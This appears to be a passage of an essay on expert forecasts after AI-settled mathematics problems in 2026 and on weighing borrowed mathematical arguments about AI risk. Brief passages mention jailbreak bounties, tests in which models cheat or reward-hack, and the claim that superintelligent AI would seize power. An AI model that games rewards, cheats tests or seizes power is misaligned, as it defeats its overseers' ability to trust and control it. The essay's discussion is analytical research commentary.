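Barak and colleagues had ruled out only one definition of obfuscation, though many people concluded that obfuscation itself was impossible. The same paper suggested a weaker definition, which requires only that if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. This seemed almost useless, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a way to achieve it, and Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed that it was enough to build much of what cryptographers had wanted from the strong version. Attackers broke several early proposals. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai gave a construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied closely, though it was far too slow for ordinary use.

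As with termination provers, a weaker guarantee than the one the theorem ruled out turned out to be both achievable and useful.

### Treating primes as random

Number theorists can't prove most of what they would like to know about how primes are distributed, so they often reason as if the primes were random. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed a model in which each whole number *n* is prime with probability 1/ln *n*, independently of the others. It predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes below a trillion, and the true number is 37,607,912,018. The difference of about 38,000 is well within the model's typical random variation of about 190,000.

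The model needs corrections, because real primes aren't independent. It predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, it predicts about 20.8 million pairs below ten billion. Hardy and Littlewood worked out the correction in 1923. If a number is an odd prime, the number two places later must also be odd, which doubles its chances of being prime. But it is also more likely than usual to be divisible by 3, which multiplies those chances by 3/4. Similar factors for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the total correction to about 1.32. The corrected prediction is 27,411,417 pairs, which is within 0.005 per cent of the true number, 27,412,679, even though nobody has published a generally accepted human proof that there are infinitely many such pairs.

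Random models have sometimes been more reliable than calculation. The Mertens conjecture was that a certain running total over the first *n* whole numbers always stays within √*n* of zero. The total rises by one for some numbers and falls by one for others, depending on whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors. The conjecture held in calculations for the first several billion numbers, but if the steps were like coin tosses, the total would eventually break the limit. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it does.

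Helmut Maier found a less obvious failure of Cramér's model the same year. According to the model, the number of primes in a stretch of length (ln *x*)³ near *x* should approach the expected number, in percentage terms, as *x* grows. For *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, such a stretch contains about 12 million numbers and should include around 53,000 primes. Maier proved that however large *x* gets, some stretches have too many primes and others too few, by a percentage that doesn't shrink to zero. He found these stretches near multiples of the product of all small primes, where the numbers not divisible by any small prime are unusually dense or sparse.

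Cramér's model had therefore been wrong about this for almost 50 years, but number theorists kept using it. Andrew Granville used Maier's idea to revise the model's prediction of the largest gaps between primes, and number theorists now know to be careful with the model when a question depends on short intervals and small divisors.

### What experts expected before 2026

AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in 2026, so we can now compare experts' expectations with the results. The random model was right about the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from the model's prediction by much more than √*n*. Bernhard Riemann called an equivalent statement "very probable" in 1859. By 2004 computers had confirmed ten trillion cases, and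 most number theorists believed the hypothesis, although Littlewood had written in 1962 that he thought it was false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it, in over 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers. Experts were right about the answer but not the timing, and at a dinner the night before the announcement, someone had asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away.

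Expectations were less settled for the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Flat four-dimensional space has infinitely many non-standard smooth versions, so it seemed possible that the sphere had some too. But proposed examples kept turning out to be ordinary spheres. In 2009 Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf, Kim Morrison and Kevin Walker planned to test one family of candidates by computer. Six days after they posted their paper, Selman Akbulut proved that the whole family was standard, and the four wrote that this made the conjecture seem more plausible.

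In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, and the accompanying papers describe infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that one of the two proofs follows a programme Morrison had helped develop. The failure of earlier candidate counterexamples had been poor evidence that all others would fail.

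Complexity theorists had firmer expectations and did worse. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed three popular conjectures:

- Finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps (3SUM).
- Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps (APSP).
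- Solving satisfiability formulas with three-part clauses and *n* variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above zero (the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH).

Gasarch had two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had looked for a fast method without finding one, and such a method would solve every problem in NP, which seemed too good to be true. He had only the first reason for believing the other three conjectures, and he wrote that he wished he had something like the second. In October 2026 AI refuted all three. AI also proved a fourth conjecture, Unique Games, which concerns puzzles that are hard to solve even approximately, so Gasarch scored himself "1-for-4".

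In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he also scored his forecasts of when that proof would come. In 2006 he expected it by 2011, and in 2016 he expected it by 2026. In January 2026 he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that lets computers calculate it quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that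 the number of operations the permanent requires grows faster than any polynomial, as Valiant expected.

The next day OpenAI proved that the fastest way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices using only arithmetic takes about *n*^2.25 steps. A method that works directly on the bits might still be faster. The school method takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers had brought the exponent down to 2.371177 by August 2026. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it could fall to 2. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) that theorists often guess that a bound is the best possible when its number is "pretty". That habit correctly suggested that 2.371177 wasn't the final answer, but it favoured 2 at least as much as 2.25. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*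 (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal.

| Claim | What experts expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Mostly true | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | Mostly true | True |
| Unique Games | Divided | True |
| 3SUM | Mostly true | False |
| APSP | Mostly true | False |
| ETH | Mostly true | False |
| Matrix exponent is 2 | Many were confident | False |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | Divided | False |

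Where there was a clear expectation, experts were right twice and wrong four times, but this tally exaggerates how badly they did. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that a single new algorithm refutes both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, so those two misses are hardly independent. The tally also covers only problems that AI managed to solve. The 372 open problems whose solutions OpenAI released in October were less than a tenth of those it had tried, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Other conjectures on which experts were right were also proved, including one about the limits of quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 (Aaronson, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026).

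All four misses were claims about exactly how fast the work grows, whereas VP ≠ VNP only separates polynomial growth from faster growth. With so few cases, the pattern may be a coincidence, but it makes sense because a belief that rests on nobody having found a better method is most fragile when a tiny improvement is enough to refute it.

The improvements were tiny in practice. The new 3SUM method takes about *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps, so, ignoring constant factors, it halves the work only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences people had drawn from the hypothesis may still be true, and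 that the result doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem. An engineer who used ETH to predict that satisfiability would remain hard in the worst case relied on a false premise, but the prediction still holds.

### How near a proof of P ≠ NP is

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson had put his confidence at 97 per cent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he reports lowering it to 95 per cent after the refutation of ETH and raising it to 96 per cent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. They disagree about when a proof will come. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he now felt in his bones that a proof was "not far". Eight days later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow told new readers not to hold their breath.

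Fortnow argues that nobody has a good approach to proving P ≠ NP. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network, and researchers don't even understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. He also denies that VP ≠ VNP brings a proof much closer, because methods restricted to arithmetic may be much weaker than ordinary computation. For instance, one can quickly test whether an arithmetic formula is always zero by trying random numbers, but the corresponding question about logical formulas is as hard as satisfiability.

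Aaronson is impressed that the new proofs end with diagonalisation, the do-the-opposite technique from Turing's halting proof. This should let them avoid a known obstacle that defeats many other approaches to P versus NP. He had also expected proving that the matrix exponent exceeds 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, but AI did it within weeks of finding the matching algorithm.

A commenter on Fortnow's post made a good objection. If AI can soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, being confident that it will fail means being confident that people would have failed for centuries. The lack of a known approach was also a poor predictor for the matrix problem. So Fortnow's forecast for his whole lifetime looks too confident. But Aaronson's "not far" has no date, so it is hardly an advance prediction, and one surprise about arithmetic doesn't show that a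 similar result about ordinary computation will come next.

### Why these fields can learn from their mistakes

Cryptographers and number theorists have often been wrong, but they usually discover their mistakes. A number theorist with a new formula for primes can check it against billions of cases in an afternoon. Cryptographers also get many chances to see whether a type of assumption fails, and they reward people who show that one does.

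In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepted 69 entries for the first round of a competition for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, and researchers tried to break them. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. Months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another surviving candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. Microsoft had offered prizes for attacks on small versions of SIKE. These were serious failures of expert judgement, but they happened before most people depended on the ciphers.

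Parts of AI safety now work in a similar way. Companies pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and researchers can run thousands of tests for reward hacking within days, so informal arguments about those questions can build up a track record. The claim that a superintelligent system will seize power has no comparable record, because researchers cannot attack many such systems and keep only the ones that survive, as cryptographers do with candidate schemes. Failed predictions about weaker systems may not settle the claim either.

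## How much an argument should change a probability

People who can't yet test a claim about superintelligent AI still have to decide how much an argument borrowed from mathematics should change their estimate of the risk. Probability theory shows which judgements that decision depends on, but it can't supply the estimate. The percentages in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

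### Allowing for a failed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. In general, the probability of an event X is

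P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is unsound) × P(unsound).

Here, a borrowed argument is sound if the theorem's conclusion holds closely enough for real systems. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 80 per cent if the argument is sound and 20 per cent if it isn't, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the argument is sound. Their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 44 per cent.

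Being certain of the theorem barely raises that 40 per cent. Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. In a borrowed argument, the proof corresponds to the calculations and the bridge assumptions mostly to the model. If the proof had a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake, the estimate would be 43.8 per cent, so a perfect computer check would add only 0.2 points. Raising the probability of the bridge assumptions from 40 to 60 per cent would add 12 points.

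Models can fail even when experts understand the theory well. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

The 20 per cent estimate of the risk if the argument fails matters too. Because bridge assumptions often fail, allowing for flaws can matter even when the risk is moderate. Ord and colleagues, who designed their method for tiny risks, thought it would make little difference to a moderate one, which is true if arguments rarely fail. In the example, 12 of the 44 points come from cases in which the argument fails. Someone who put the risk in those cases at 5 per cent would get 35 per cent overall. A critic who completely refuted the argument would lower the first person's estimate only to 20 per cent.

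The same is true of reassuring arguments. Suppose an argument from computational hardness has an even chance of holding, and an AI catastrophe is impossible if it holds. If the risk is 20 per cent when the argument fails, the overall risk is still 10 per cent.

Most borrowed arguments need several bridge assumptions. If there are four, and each is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a method that scores structured arguments for an AI system's safety by treating every sub-claim as independent and essential. Each extra claim then lowers the total, so confidence in a long argument can quickly fall close to zero. A critic could use the same method to make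 any argument look hopeless by splitting its assumptions into enough pieces.

### Treating an argument as evidence

Someone who lacks the time or mathematical knowledge to judge the bridge assumptions can instead ask how likely they would be to encounter such a persuasive argument if its conclusion were false. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the probability that an equally persuasive argument exists is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is then 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, rises to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent.

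A 60 per cent chance of a persuasive argument for a false claim is plausible, because mathematics contains many theorems and people who already favour a conclusion can search for one that seems to support it. Computational hardness alone has inspired arguments both that AI can't become very powerful and that nobody will be able to verify its safety.

An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would do little to settle the disagreement among experts. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 per cent of 1,321 AI researchers gave answers from 0 to 70 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent. The argument would move someone at 5 per cent to about 7 per cent and someone at 70 per cent to about 78 per cent, leaving them further apart in percentage points.

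The two methods are alternatives. Someone who has already used the first formula to account for an argument shouldn't also multiply the odds by 1.5 because the argument exists, since that would count it twice.

One objection to both methods is that nobody knows where to get the numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people cannot avoid using rough probabilities from expert judgement. This justifies using such numbers, but not trusting a single figure. If the argument's chance of holding could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the first example gives a range of 32 to 56 per cent.

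### Arguments that share an assumption

Five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise a probability of 20 per cent to about 65 per cent. People often present the case for AI risk as many separate arguments for the same conclusion. But several of these arguments rely on the assumption that an advanced AI will have a stable goal and choose its actions by how well they serve it. The coherence argument tries to establish this assumption, while arguments from instrumental convergence and the catastrophic version of Goodhart's law usually take it for granted. If the assumption is false, all of these arguments become weaker.

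Suppose one argument has raised the estimate from 20 to 27 per cent. Anyone who accepts its main assumption can easily construct others, whether or not the conclusion is true. If each new argument had a 95 per cent chance of appearing if the conclusion were true and a 90 per cent chance if it were false, four more would raise the estimate only to about 32 per cent. If the new arguments were certain to appear in either case, they would not change the estimate.

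Engineers face the same problem when they combine measurements. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that the assumption of independence often fails because several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model. Agreement between AI systems can mislead in a similar way. When researchers asked more than 200 language models about existential risk, the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the human experts gave. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 200 people who had reached the same view separately.

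Independent arguments can together change a probability a lot. Ord and colleagues describe how the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assessed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They used a series of arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured similar black holes made by cosmic rays. If it was both stable and uncharged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would have destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

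If two independent arguments each have a 40 per cent chance of holding, at least one holds with probability 64 per cent. If the risk is 80 per cent when at least one holds and 20 per cent when neither does, the first formula gives an overall estimate of about 58 per cent. If the two arguments always hold or fail together, the estimate is 44 per cent, the same as for one argument alone. Someone who wants to strengthen the case for AI risk should therefore look for evidence that doesn't need the shared assumption. Tests in which models cheat are an example, because a model can cheat without having any stable goal.

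### Ngo's demand for predictions

The probability people assign to a bridge assumption depends partly on how much they trust the theory behind it. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated what justifies that trust. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to be dangerous partly because of what he called consequentialism, which roughly means choosing actions by their expected results. He regarded expected utility theory as a more technical version of the same idea.

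Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory, because people easily overestimate how strongly known facts support an elegant theory. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He accepted, for instance, that evolutionary psychology explains some obvious facts, but pointed out that many people have misapplied it and that this is hard to detect without asking for predictions. A theory that makes such strong claims about machines nobody has built should also reveal something new about things people can check.

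Yudkowsky answered that most of utility theory's deep predictions look like common sense because people noticed the facts first. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex. This seems obvious, but without the theory of evolution there would be no reason to expect creatures to enjoy reproducing rather than rolling down hills. He thought the Apollo programme was strong evidence for utility theory, since brains that evolved for life on the savanna also took people to the Moon. He argued that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them because the facts are already known will still make forecasts, but with another, unstated theory.

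He did forecast one thing, that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to weigh outcomes by value and possible futures by likelihood, and roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources between plans. Mazeika and colleagues' later results on lotteries fit this forecast but support it only modestly, because they cover models' stated choices and not how models divide resources.

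Yudkowsky also compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has a guess about which way is north. That person should follow the guess, but less confidently than if they had a map. Ngo could accept this as advice to the person in the forest. He was more concerned with bystanders who can't check the guess and must decide whether to follow.

### Probability theory or gravity

In a later exchange, reproduced in the published conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world that astronomers used to predict the existence of Neptune, but probability theory is a way of reasoning, and nobody trusts it because of a discovery like that. It would have been odd to ask Newton for proof that calculus was powerful mathematics before letting him apply it to the planets. It made more sense to ask whether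 the planets moved as his equations described. Yudkowsky thought people should likewise ask whether AI systems will resemble the agents in utility theory.

A commenter argued more forcefully that some principles follow so directly from basic facts that a missing prediction hardly counts against them. For example, energy conservation follows from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. The commenter said a critic of such a principle has to identify the condition that fails, and thought Ngo had not done this for utility theory.

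Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's idea was clear enough to make predictions. Expected utility is well defined in simple gambles, but what it means for a large neural network is much less clear. The financier George Soros has a theory of "reflexivity", about how investors' beliefs change the markets they are trying to understand, and its supporters can find examples of it everywhere. Ngo wanted advance predictions because they help separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors", just as asking someone to bet helps reveal whether they mean what they say. Calculus didn't need this test because it was clear how to apply it to a moving planet. He also thought it unfair to expect critics to find the exact flaw, because they would then have to accept any grand theory linking AI to capitalism or symbolic logic until they had refuted it.

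Yudkowsky is right that a theorem doesn't need experimental support. But mathematics can't answer his own question of whether real systems are close to the abstraction, which concerns the bridge assumptions. The comparison with probability theory therefore answers Ngo's objection as it applies to the theorem, but the forecast is still open to it.

### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth tried to provide the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium needs supplies such as energy, amino acids and fats, and can often turn one substance into another and back again. Doing both at once would waste energy. Wentworth predicted that biologists could assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. A cell that broke this rule could lose energy in a loop of reactions, much as an agent loses money in a money pump.

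Wentworth expected exceptions, since a cell may burn energy to keep a chemical at a steady level or to respond quickly to a change. One commenter worried that such exceptions could be used to explain away any result. Wentworth answered that they could be tested too. If biologists investigated an apparently wasteful loop and found that it served no hidden purpose, that would be strong evidence against the theory. He said he had seen no experiments on the question, so he was making the prediction in advance.

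Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it. A successful test would still do little to settle the argument about AI. Most biologists would expect natural selection to remove pointless waste even without utility theory, so only the stricter claim about a single set of values would do much to distinguish the theory from its rivals. Bacteria have also had billions of years of selection for efficiency, so the result may not carry over to a neural network trained for a few months.

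### Old facts and new predictions

Philosophers have argued about the value of predictions since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicted something surprising must be true, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that it makes no difference whether a hypothesis comes before or after the facts that support it. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis early usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason gives it the extra support.

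A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the order can still matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and guesses that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. The second person's last guess deserves far more trust. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so they almost certainly have a reliable method. Correct predictions are valuable, on this view, because they are evidence that the method behind them is reliable. Most philosophers who favour predictions now defend some version of it, which Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls weak predictivism.

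Known facts can also be excellent evidence. Deborah Mayo points out that someone who calculates a class's average test score from the students' marks builds the answer to fit the data, but a wrong answer would not fit. Dellsén adds that old data have an advantage over new data, because nobody could have faked them to support a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. Yudkowsky's main example shares this advantage, since nobody went to the Moon to support utility theory.

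John Worrall's account explains why such examples may still provide little support. Scientists can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the pattern of light and dark bands it produces, but the pattern supports that wavelength only if they already have reason to think that light is a wave. Utility theory has a similar adjustable part, because observers usually infer people's utilities from their behaviour. That behaviour supports the inferred utilities only if there is independent reason to think that people maximise utility. The theory is especially easy to adjust, since even Shah's twitching robot maximises some utility function. Ngo's demand is therefore more reasonable for utility theory than it would be for a theory with no adjustable parts.

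### A correct argument about the wrong subject

An argument can also fail because its subject turns out not to matter much. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance, and emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. In the following years, AI advanced quickly because people trained larger networks on more computers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had not been wrong about what self-improvement would do, but that other things had happened first. He considered "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter" a different kind of mistake from a wrong argument about the right subject.

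Ngo replied that a forecast needs the further premise that nothing else will make the theory irrelevant. If that premise is false, an argument that relies on it is wrong after all. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

This premise belongs in P(sound), along with the other bridge assumptions. Yudkowsky thought that calling the world messy is uninformative unless one can also say which way the mess will push the result. Ngo thought it pushes the result away from whatever the theory predicts. The formula partly supports Ngo's view, because every extra way for an argument to fail moves the estimate towards what the risk would be without that argument. This lowers the estimate towards 20 per cent in the first example, but raises it when the argument is reassuring.

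### Realism about rationality

Ngo had described a broader version of the disagreement in 2018, under the name "realism about rationality". Momentum and evolutionary fitness are both useful scientific ideas. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum, but biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum. On this view, it makes sense to study perfectly rational agents first and expect real ones to resemble them more closely as they become more capable.

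Ngo doubted this. He later explained that some ideas stop making sense when taken to the limit. Biologists can compare the fitness of two finches, but it is unclear what a perfectly fit organism would be. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he told the podcast host Filan that studying ideal intelligence to understand the first human-level AI was like designing a train by asking what happens to it near the speed of light. He also said that dog breeding, in some abstract sense, rewards dogs that would take over the world, but nobody worries about this because breeding has not pushed their motives that way. Still, he thought Yudkowsky used utility functions to point towards a better theory that nobody had yet worked out.

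Abram Demski, who studied the theory of agents at Yudkowsky's research institute, objected that Ngo had misdescribed his side's view. Demski thought rationality probably was more like fitness, but still worth studying. Fitness is a messy idea, he argued, but biologists would have been foolish not to want the theory of evolution. Rohin Shah replied that people can build reliable technology on exact theories because small errors don't accumulate as they add layers of reasoning. A rough understanding of fitness is much less useful for this. Someone who wants to know how an antidepressant works, for example, should study what happens when an animal takes it. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, distinguishes Shah's claim that theories of real agents will stay too imprecise to build on from Ngo's apparent claim that there are no such theories to find.

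Shah's point matters more for borrowed arguments. A rough theory may be good enough to suggest that capable agents will tend to avoid waste. It is much less safe to infer from that what such an agent would want, then whether it would resist people, and then whether it would win.

The argument resumed when Alex_Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his theoretical work on agents. A critic replied that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a million similar ones don't, and people remember only the successes. Another commenter, aysja, answered by citing Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic's best response was that scientists came to trust such theories only after checking them against observations.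 Turing's mathematics needed no experiment, but people still had to find out which of its results matter for real computers, as the history of termination provers shows.

Ngo has since written that his position shifted dramatically over several years and that he now basically endorses a view very close to the one he had criticised. He thinks people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

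A change of mind like Ngo's should affect an estimate of AI risk, but it changes only one of the several assumptions behind the argument. Suppose someone used to give a 30 per cent chance that a simple, exact theory of agents exists, and now gives 80 per cent. If such a theory exists, they give a 50 per cent chance that expected utility theory is close to it and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that trained networks behave roughly as it describes. The chance that all three assumptions hold rises from 9 to 24 per cent. If the risk is again 80 per cent when the argument holds and 20 per cent when it doesn't, their overall estimate rises from about 25 to 34 per cent.

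## Standards for assessing a borrowed argument

A borrowed argument's chance of holding depends mostly on its bridge assumptions, and past cases show where those tend to fail. The last column of the table gives the main gap between theorem and outcome. "Worst case" means the theorem covered the hardest inputs while people mostly met easier ones. "Definition" means a word had a narrower meaning in the theorem than in the forecast. "Idealised agents" means the theorem's players were more calculating or more capable than real ones.

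| Theorem | Forecast | Outcome | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting is undecidable | No tool can usefully prove that programs stop | Wrong | Worst case |
| Virus detection is undecidable | Scanners will keep making mistakes | Right | None |
| Satisfiability is NP-complete | Large formulas are out of reach | Wrong | Worst case |
| Finding numbers with a given total is NP-complete | A cipher built on this problem is safe | Wrong | Worst case |
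| Folding on a grid is NP-hard | Computers can't predict protein structures | Wrong | Worst case |
| Classical generalisation bounds | Models with more parameters than examples predict badly | Wrong | Worst case |
| Limits of single-layer perceptrons | Neural networks are a dead end | Wrong | Definition |
| Strong obfuscation is impossible | Nobody can usefully scramble programs | Wrong | Definition |
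| Random-oracle security proofs | Schemes stay secure with real hash functions | Mostly right | Definition |
| Selfish mining can pay | Miners will attack whenever it pays | Mostly wrong | Idealised agents |
| One-round prisoner's dilemma | No AI lab will pause while rivals carry on | Wrong | Idealised agents |
| Debate works under optimal play | Debate will help weak judges | Partly right | Idealised agents |
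| Goodhart theorems | AI systems will exploit flawed rewards | Right | None |

The table doesn't give a success rate, because surprising failures get more attention than dull successes. A programmer who saves a year by dropping a task after hearing that it is undecidable rarely gets written about. A forecast can also be correct for reasons other than the theorem. Virus scanners do make mistakes, as forecast, but mainly because virus writers adapt. The table omits the coherence and power-seeking theorems because their most important forecasts concern systems that nobody has built.

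### When an analogy is plausible

A borrowed argument treats a real system as analogous to a mathematical one, so philosophers' work on analogies applies to it. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, though textbooks often recommend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows why with an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour usually live in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

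The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the similarities must be clearly connected, in the better-known case, to the feature the arguer wants to carry over. Second, it must be possible for the same connection to hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but Bartha would look only at what the proof for rectangles uses, which is that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A box has three pairs of matching faces, so the areas of one face from each pair have a fixed sum. Their product is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest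 product when they are equal, so the cube has the largest volume.

The same method reveals the flaw in the forecast about perceptrons. The proof that they can't compute parity works only if every unit that sees just part of the image feeds directly into one weighted sum. Networks with more layers aren't built this way, so the proof doesn't apply to them. It would still apply if the only difference were the number of pixels.

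Bartha's conditions are easiest to meet when people know little about the new case, because they then know of few ways it differs from the familiar one. This makes the conditions too lenient for arguments about superintelligent AI. But Bartha claims only that an analogy that meets them deserves investigation, not that its conclusion is probable. Many borrowed arguments about AI risk do deserve investigation.

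Bartha doubts that a purely mathematical resemblance can support a claim about the physical world. Defenders of bolder analogies can point to the philosopher Mark Steiner, who cites cases in physics where one apparently did, such as Erwin Schrödinger's guess at a relativistic wave equation. But physicists could test such guesses in the laboratory and discard the bad ones.

### Lessons from impossibility theorems in physics

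Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory would add facts about each particle that determine every result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics, and many physicists considered the question closed for about thirty years.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify von Neumann's faulty assumption that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. Measuring an electron's spin in one direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units, and so does measuring it at right angles. Quantum theory also defines the sum of these two quantities, which gives +√2 or −√2 when measured. Over many electrons, the averages do add up. But if hidden variables fixed the results for a single electron, its averages would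 be those results, and two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. The assumption therefore excludes hidden variables from the start. A hidden-variable theory only needs the averages to add up over many electrons, which is possible.

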